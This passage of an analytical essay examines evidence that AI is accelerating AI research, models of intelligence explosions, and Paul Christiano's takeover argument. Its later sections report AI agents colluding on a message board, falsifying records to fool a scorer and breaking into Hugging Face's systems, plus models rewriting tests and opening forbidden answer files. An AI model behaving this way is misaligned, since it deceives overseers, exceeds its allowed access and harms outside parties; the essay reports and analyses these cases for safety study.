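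METR's access to unreleased models makes the single-jump explanation much less likely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. Their scores continued the faster trend. In the document published with its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and adding the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

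METR's estimate covers only about a year and so few models that one unusually good or bad result can noticeably change the rate. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other reasonable analyses, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 times, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times.

METR got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which made its recent growth look faster than it was. If its real growth before October 2025 was 20% faster than the scores suggest, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The other explanation METR offers is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

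The AECI also consists largely of tasks with answers that a computer can check. AI companies can most easily train models on these tasks, because they can reward every correct answer automatically. AI could be improving at them twice as fast as before while its judgement about which experiments to run improves at the old rate. METR says it doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. But it also notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

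### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and forecasts for future models.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that a full account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

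This excuse is reasonable, but it would also be convenient for a company with something to hide. METR itself says that readers have to trust it more than they should on a question this important. It wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together, so the missing pages probably don't contain a proof. They may still make a stronger case than the public evidence, which is what Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying.

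There are other reasons for caution. Bot Mutiny notes that one member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

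METR has criticised Anthropic before, which counts in its favour. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but said the evidence was inadequate, because the staff survey was too small and crude and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also said the argument ignored the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

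Something similar happened with Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but Benzinga (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the company had passed 2 overall. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

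The tiny difference between 1.97 and 2 matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

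### The companies' own numbers

Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than METR's estimate suggests. In informal Slack polls in October, staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

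A productivity multiplier of this kind is a much stronger claim than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier claim of a 4x multiplier. Taken literally, that claim means Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post called this very unlikely.

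People may answer 12 because they are thinking of tasks that AI does well. An engineer who builds 12 small tools in the time one used to take is 12 times as productive at building tools, but without AI she might never have built 11 of them. And if all the researchers worked 12 times as fast with the same computers, they would soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

Code is easier to count than productivity. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that its engineers were adding 8 times as much code as in 2021–2025, and that Claude wrote over 80% of it. The company also said that the 8 times figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

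Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code, and the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have at least doubled their research output. Others at METR disagreed. A standard economics formula shows how someone could get a number of this size. Suppose research depends on code and on everything else, with code given a weight of one third. If researchers spend the same share of their time on code as before but produce 8 times as much of it, their total output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2.

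Arvind Narayanan similarly assumed that coding was a third of an engineer's work, but he calculated a maximum gain of only 1.5 times. In his calculation, engineers write the same amount of code in no time. In the formula above, they write more code because it is easier to produce, and the extra code has some value. If much of it is padding or needs a lot of checking, the gain could be smaller than either figure.

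Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, where models have to speed up some training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody outside the company has audited these figures, which Anthropic released just after filing to sell shares to the public. The figures also concern coding, where AI is strongest.

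In September Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a systematic mistake by Claude about its own role would affect the result. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

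The index and the AECI measure different things. Chan's paper on tracking automation (2026) likewise treats the extent of automation and the pace of AI progress as separate quantities, the first of which could affect the second. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would be twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. In practice, AI also helps with work that people lead, and it doesn't do its own share instantly. But the calculation shows why a fast-rising index can go with a modest speed-up for a while, and why the last few tasks that need people have such a large effect on the speed of research.

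Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting them. It could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". These abilities are well short of those of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

OpenAI made a comparable claim on 6 September, saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and choose what to research. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. So the intern may finish a task of several days, but somebody probably has to step in along the way. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, which would need much less help,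 by March 2028.

### When developers felt faster and were slower

METR had a particular reason to distrust people's opinions of their own productivity. Between February and June 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took about 20% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they still thought it had made them about 20% faster.

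The best tools in the trial came from early 2025, but many people still quote this result as if it described today's AI. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more people and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its data. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. The people who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate how much AI helped.

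Becker and colleagues had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. They couldn't accurately record how long a task took when a developer was running several agents at once. The follow-up therefore can't show how much AI helps, but developers' refusal to give it up suggests that many of them found it very useful.

Later surveys have given more moderate numbers than Anthropic's polls. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which the typical participant said AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. Looking back, participants said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when it was slowing down experienced developers in the trial. METR gave tentative reasons to think these answers were too high as well.

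The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had cut their time to about 0.8 times what it would have been, but it had increased it to 1.2 times, so they were wrong by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their estimate of 12 would become 8, which is still four times METR's figure for the company. Most of the gap between the staff's estimate and METR's must therefore have some other explanation. The staff may be much worse at judging their productivity than the developers were, or large individual gains may disappear when everyone has to wait for the same computers and the same few decisions.

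### Shorter horizons on real work

Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, thinks forecasters have trusted benchmarks far too much. In September 2026, he interpreted OpenAI's data on its own research tasks as showing little improvement. He developed the argument that November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using newer data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI.

Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extending benchmark trends gives horizons 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or the METR trend would suggest.

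Naam attributes this to the kind of task that benchmarks contain. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so it leaves out much of the mess of a real job. A researcher's request might depend on a conversation from last week, for example, or turn out to be a bad idea halfway through. Naam says that METR understands the problem and is working on better tests.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would damage near-date forecasts much less than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work is about 20 months behind the benchmarks. The forecasts would be late but still roughly right about the speed. A widening gap is worse for them, because AI's horizon on real work is then growing more slowly than on benchmarks, and the delay gets longer each month. Naam's most important claim is therefore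 that the horizon on real work grew slowly from June to October, a period of only four months.

Slow growth in company data could also arise because people tend to give AI harder work as it gets better. An engineer who gave it neat four-hour tasks in June might give it vague ones in October, after learning that it could handle the neat ones. The success rate for four-hour tasks could then stay flat even though the AI had improved. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, but those tasks are less like real work.

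Naam's findings conflict with any forecast that treats a benchmark horizon as the length of project an AI can be trusted with. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic tried to allow for the difference between the two by requiring a very long horizon or by adding time for gaps such as difficulty working without clear instructions. Naam's data suggest that these gaps may be closing more slowly than Lifland and Jurkovic hoped.

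His findings don't conflict with METR's estimate for Anthropic in the same way. An AI that rarely finishes a messy two-day project alone could still double the pace of research if it writes the code, finds mistakes and sets up experiments for people who know what they want. Anthropic's staff gave METR roughly this description. On this reading, AI is already speeding up research considerably, but removing people from the process may be harder than the benchmark trends imply.

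The two results also come from different companies. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published task records as detailed as OpenAI's. If it did, people could see whether Anthropic, which has the best evidence of faster progress, also has AI that can finish real projects on its own.

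## Would faster AI research keep accelerating?

If Anthropic kept improving its models at twice its old pace, it would make about 28 months of progress in the 14 months from November 2026 to the end of 2027. That might be enough to reach a worrying milestone, but it is far slower than in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September. Progress would approach that rate only if it kept accelerating, with each generation of AI speeding up work on the next.

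*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

"Unquestionably" was too strong, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that steady progress takes more and more research in industries from farming to semiconductors.

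### More researchers, harder problems

Economists have a simple model of this race. Let S be the quality of a company's AI software, such as how much it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be its research effort. Then

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) shows how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve the software at half the percentage rate once S has doubled.

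While humans do the research, R depends on how many people the company hires. Once AI does all of it, R depends on S too, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If R rises in proportion to S, the equation becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is bigger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, there is a software intelligence explosion, the "software-only singularity" that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. If r is below 1, progress fades unless the company adds more hardware.

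Suppose λ is 1. At r = 1.2, β is 0.83, so each doubling of S takes 2^(0.83 − 1), or 0.89, times as long as the last. An infinite series of these doublings would take 1/(1 − 0.89), or about nine, times as long as the first. At r = 0.7, β is 1.43 and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for unlimited doublings |
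|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 20 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 45 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 28 months | 41 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | 22 months | 25 months |

An explosion at r = 1.2 would be hard to recognise early on. The first four doublings would take 15 months, compared with 18 months at a steady pace, and a company could easily attribute that difference to a few good ideas.

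The starting speed matters as much as r. The 4.5 months is a recent estimate of how long software progress takes to double training efficiency while humans still run the research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that full automation would give OpenAI the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models. The calculation is based on OpenAI's hardware capacity, which is enough to generate about ten trillion tokens (small chunks of text) a day, and on the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI models used on benchmark runs of up to eight hours. If this extra labour cut the first doubling to one month, ten doublings at r = 1.2 would take about six months.

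### Limits on the explosion

Nothing can keep doubling forever. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects infinite growth, and Chan and colleagues say r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, at which point progress would level off.

How much this helps depends on how far away the limits are, which nobody knows. If software could double only three more times, an explosion would stop after making it eight times better. If it could double 20 times, it could become a million times better in about three years at r = 1.2. Physical limits rule out infinite intelligence, but AI might become superintelligent long before reaching them.

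The time needed to turn an improvement into a new model is a more immediate constraint. In the equation, progress is continuous, but a company has to build and train each new model before it can help with research. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1, and its growth rate per three months equals the square of its current level. If it improves continuously, its ability becomes infinite after three months. If each gain arrives only at the end of a three-month training run, its ability rises from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806 by the end of the year. With the delay, growth is far slower in the first few months but still explosive.

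Three months is realistic, since Chan and colleagues say the largest training runs can take that long or longer. A company might avoid the delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues don't know how much the model could improve this way. Even two or three unavoidable training runs would take up much of 2027.

### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for explosive progress. But the 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last was entirely above 1.

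Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else slows progress, progress becomes ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months.

The λ in this calculation is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, although economists usually expect researchers to get in each other's way. With the same r of about 1.4 but a λ of 1, reaching ten times the speed would take 23 months.

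The assumed starting pace makes a similar difference. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of recent algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to tenfold a year. With Chan and colleagues' λ and β, progress reaches ten times its starting speed in about 14 months if it starts at tenfold a year, and in about 29 months if it starts at threefold.

The estimates of r also have problems that more data of the same kind wouldn't fix. AI companies were rapidly adding hardware during the period covered, and some of the progress credited to better ideas may have depended on that hardware. If so, the estimates would be too high for a world in which hardware stayed fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill had to estimate research effort from the number of people publishing papers in each area, and counting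 too many or too few related fields could make their estimates too high or too low.

It is also unclear what S should measure. Ord says models like this one describe a "labour explosion", in which a company can run more and more AI researchers of the same quality. He treats the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

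In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated the size of an explosion by combining r with guesses about the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to physical limits. They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Kokotajlo and Erdil debated a more extreme scenario, with ten years of progress in perhaps six months.

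### The need for experiments

The most common objection to this argument is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Twenty million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

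How much they would achieve depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when a company can easily replace one with the other. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important and a company gets 1,000 times as much labour with no new hardware. The standard formula gives very different results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speeds up by a factor of |
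|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 266 |

At 0.5, even infinite labour would only double the speed, so a company in this position could fully automate its research without causing an explosion.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, labour and computing power were good substitutes. In the other, where experiments had to grow with the largest models, they were such poor substitutes that a software explosion looked impossible. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

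The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. They already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and AI might become much better at this. AI could also work on problems that need few or no experiments. More efficient software only partly helps, because it reduces the computing power a given experiment needs but also lets the company train larger models, which may need larger experiments.

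Some improvements also work much better at scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is a large improvement with a lot of computing power but a fairly small one without it. If most good ideas are like this, small experiments will miss them, and better ideas won't help much without more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also respond to this, arguing that companies had little reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed amount of hardware because they expected to have more every year. Millions of AI researchers with no new chips would have a very good reason to look for such methods, but we don't know whether there is much to find.

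AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thinks this labour is worth the hardware, which is some evidence that computing for experiments is not yet a very tight bottleneck. However, the share probably started tiny, and the first few AI assistants are likely to be more useful than later ones.

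Companies could easily learn more by asking their research managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. If managers expected almost no gain from doubling the researchers alone, the compute objection would look very strong.

### Research taste

When experiments are scarce, it helps to choose them well. AI researchers call this skill research taste. It includes picking promising directions, designing useful experiments and learning from the results. Many people suppose it will be the last important thing humans contribute to AI research.

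The AI Futures Project made taste central to its forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages:

1. AI improves at coding until it becomes an Automated Coder (AC), so good that a leading developer would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using it.
2. AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).
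3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. By then, it is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the typical professional, in nearly all intellectual work.

Better coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The fastest takeoffs therefore usually need what the project calls a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's abilities quicker than the last. This happens if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. In some of the project's simulations, the step from SAR to superintelligence takes a few months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more hardware.

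With Lifland's numbers, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of an AC and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because AI might also speed up chip production and the rest of the economy. So in December 2025, Lifland, a leading short-window forecaster, thought a takeoff of under a year was possible but unlikely, even counting from the day AI could do all the coding. Kokotajlo thought the model was the best available, but trusted its takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when an AC would arrive. The project has since allowed for the time needed to retrain models, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

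AI may be learning to choose the next step in research before it can reliably carry it out, so taste may not be the last skill it learns. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Yet Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. But choosing a sensible next step is much easier than predicting which line of research will matter in two years.

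Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest goes very quickly at first and then slows down. Better AI is like a taller robot, so whether research keeps accelerating depends on whether the apples each robot picks help enough with building the next one.

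Progress can also stall because AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by just under half, and further improvements to that process will make little difference. Researchers could face a similar limit. In one of Kwa's scenarios for Anthropic, they can write code at least 23 times as fast but are only 2.75 times as productive, because the rest of their work limits them.

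An intelligence explosion could also be lopsided, with AI improving much faster at some tasks than others. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to improve rapidly in areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, than in everything at once. Such an AI might be superhuman at making training cheaper but still be a poor political strategist. It could do a lot of damage through hacking, but it would be further from a general takeover than one would expect from its research speed. It might also use its research skills to find a way to learn the abilities it lacks.

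### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that AI progress could not yet sustain its own acceleration, meaning that it would not keep speeding up without more people or hardware.

The calculation starts from estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. This suggests that doubling research effort yields about one doubling of efficiency, which amounts to assuming that r is 1. Past data also suggested that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would have to make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

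Nobody has measured the real figure. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it roughly from the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

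The staff were probably exaggerating, and engineering is only part of research, so the true average could be well below 9%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point has been adding more as models improve. So the newest models could be closer to 15%.

The threshold is also uncertain. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, each point would only have to add about 8%, so 9% would be enough. The comparison is inexact because the two studies measure research effort differently. Still, the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on r, which is poorly known.

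In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham called the estimates "very loose" and said the most uncertain part was how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI improves. They described several ways an acceleration might fade, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled might seem to show that the loop is now strong enough. However, a loop can be too weak to sustain itself and still make progress much faster. Suppose it has 60% of the strength it needs, as 9% out of 15% would suggest. Each unit of algorithmic progress from people and new hardware then leads to another 0.6 units through better AI, which lead to another 0.36, and so on:

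1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5

Algorithms would improve two and a half times as fast, and the pace would then level off. With *AI 2027*'s even split between algorithms and computing power, overall progress would be 1.75 times as fast. That is close to METR's central estimate, so the doubling is roughly what we would expect from a feedback loop that isn't yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

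Anthropic's staff polls give no sign that the loop suddenly became stronger either. The productivity gain staff reported rose from four times with Mythos Preview to 12 times with the best internal model in October, six months later. Anthropic's models have recently improved by about 26 points a year on the company's own index, so they would have gained about 13 points in that time. Tripling over 13 points is again about 9% a point. The polls are poor evidence, though, and Anthropic's index may not match the ECI exactly.

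Other parts of METR's report are more worrying. METR thought AI's contribution to the acceleration was growing, according to The Indian Express, and tentatively saw no bottleneck ahead. If 60% became 80%, the same calculation would give five times the old algorithmic pace instead of two and a half. At 100%, the pace would have no upper limit. Small improvements in the loop therefore matter more as the figure approaches 100%.

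Even then, the acceleration would take time. If AI took over all AI research in mid-2027, progress would reach ten times today's pace around the end of 2028, according to Chan and colleagues' central calculation. Reaching that speed within 2027 would require an earlier handover to AI, a large jump in speed at the handover, or a much higher r.

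## Would very capable AI bring an irreversible loss of control quickly?

Even if AI research keeps accelerating and some company has superintelligence by the end of 2027, people could still be in charge a year later. They would lose control only if they also built a system with aims they didn't intend, failed to correct it, and then failed to stop it.

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026 and argued in them that all of this could happen soon. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the relevant training methods, which made chatbots such as ChatGPT usable. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026.

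### From high scores to a takeover

Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, much as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would have about as much chance as one person fighting the US military. Christiano and Wiblin add in their published text of the lectures that many people would quite likely die during the takeover or soon afterwards. Christiano would want to prevent a takeover even if everyone survived, because people would no longer govern themselves.

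His argument begins with how AI models are normally trained. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a task, scores the result and strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. But a model that cheats convincingly gets the same reward as one that does the work, as NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* explains. For example, a model that has to make a program pass some tests might rewrite the tests.

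Developers can penalise cheating only when they notice it. Suppose they catch nine in ten crude cheats and one in ten subtle ones. Training will then eliminate the crude cheating and leave most of the subtle cheating, so the model may look much more honest than it is. Christiano says that penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly, and that developers can't yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

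He then considers far more capable systems with these habits. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that, based on progress since 2018, he thinks there could be billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. Humans set these systems' tests, read their records and can switch them off. A system that cares about its score and plans well might score higher by taking control of the scoring than by doing its task, and it would then have a reason to stop people from taking that control back. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument with a high score as the final goal instead of paperclips.

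Two parts of this argument are doubtful. Models might chase scores only in tests and behave normally otherwise, and a model that seeks a high score today may have no goals about who controls the world next year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), accepts most of the argument but lists several ways it could end better, such as the AI getting its reward and no longer seeking control, or judging a takeover too risky. He thinks many people doubt that a cheating incident could escalate into something irreversible, and that this doubt is a large part of their disagreement with Christiano.

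### What OpenAI's agents did in July

The best evidence about the first half of the argument comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another, but hundreds of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

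METR sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days to find out why, one of them on contract from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the trouble started with a flawed test, whose creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another on a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

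Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the rest might learn something about the scorer. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. They were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. Early reports assumed that they wanted the answers, but most already had a way to produce those.

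Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to join, according to the LessWrong post about the investigation.

About 7% of the transcripts the investigators read contained false records of what an agent had done. All the examples came from small, obvious tests, and the false records were meant to fool the scorer. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst cases, an agent wrote a misleading description of a harmful code change.

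| | The agents in July | A takeover attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A passing score on a test | Lasting control over what people can do |
| Attitude to humans | Mostly ignored them | Would treat them as obstacles |
| False records | Aimed at an automated scorer | Would have to fool human investigators too |
| Teamwork | About 1,200 agents, with organisers and volunteers | At least as much |
| How long it lasted | Days | Would have to survive shutdowns and new models |

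Christiano says the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. By his account, the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Both differences are in motive, and the two sides disagree mostly about whether AI systems will develop such motives. The incident is much better evidence that AI agents can work together on a forbidden project than that they will want to take over.

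What happened also has some fairly ordinary explanations. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, so the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI had also switched off filters that would probably have blocked much of the attack, because it wanted to measure hacking ability.

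The investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, many of which were millions of tokens long, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. It made mistakes that a careful human wouldn't have made, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that it lied to them. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano predicts that people will soon depend on AI to measure and review other AI, as the investigators did here, because they can't follow the work themselves.

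### Are present models well behaved?

Most people who use AI every day have never seen it attack anyone. Even in July, no more than 6% of the agents used the message board, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But joining the attack was normal among the agents that found the board and stayed, so the overall figure may be low only because few agents had the opportunity.

AI models cheat a lot in tests that deliberately give them the opportunity. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat. The models often admitted it when asked, but in more than half of cases they didn't accept that they had done anything wrong.

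The Center for AI Safety hid a file containing the answer in each of its test tasks. The Ukrainian outlet 24tv reports that OpenAI's Astra used these files in 48% of trials, the lowest rate of any model, and xAI's Grok 4.6 in 82%. Nobody had told the models not to use the files, which makes these rates less damning. But after seven failed attempts to design a protein, one of Anthropic's Opus models wrote that it shouldn't look at another agent's results, then opened them a second later.

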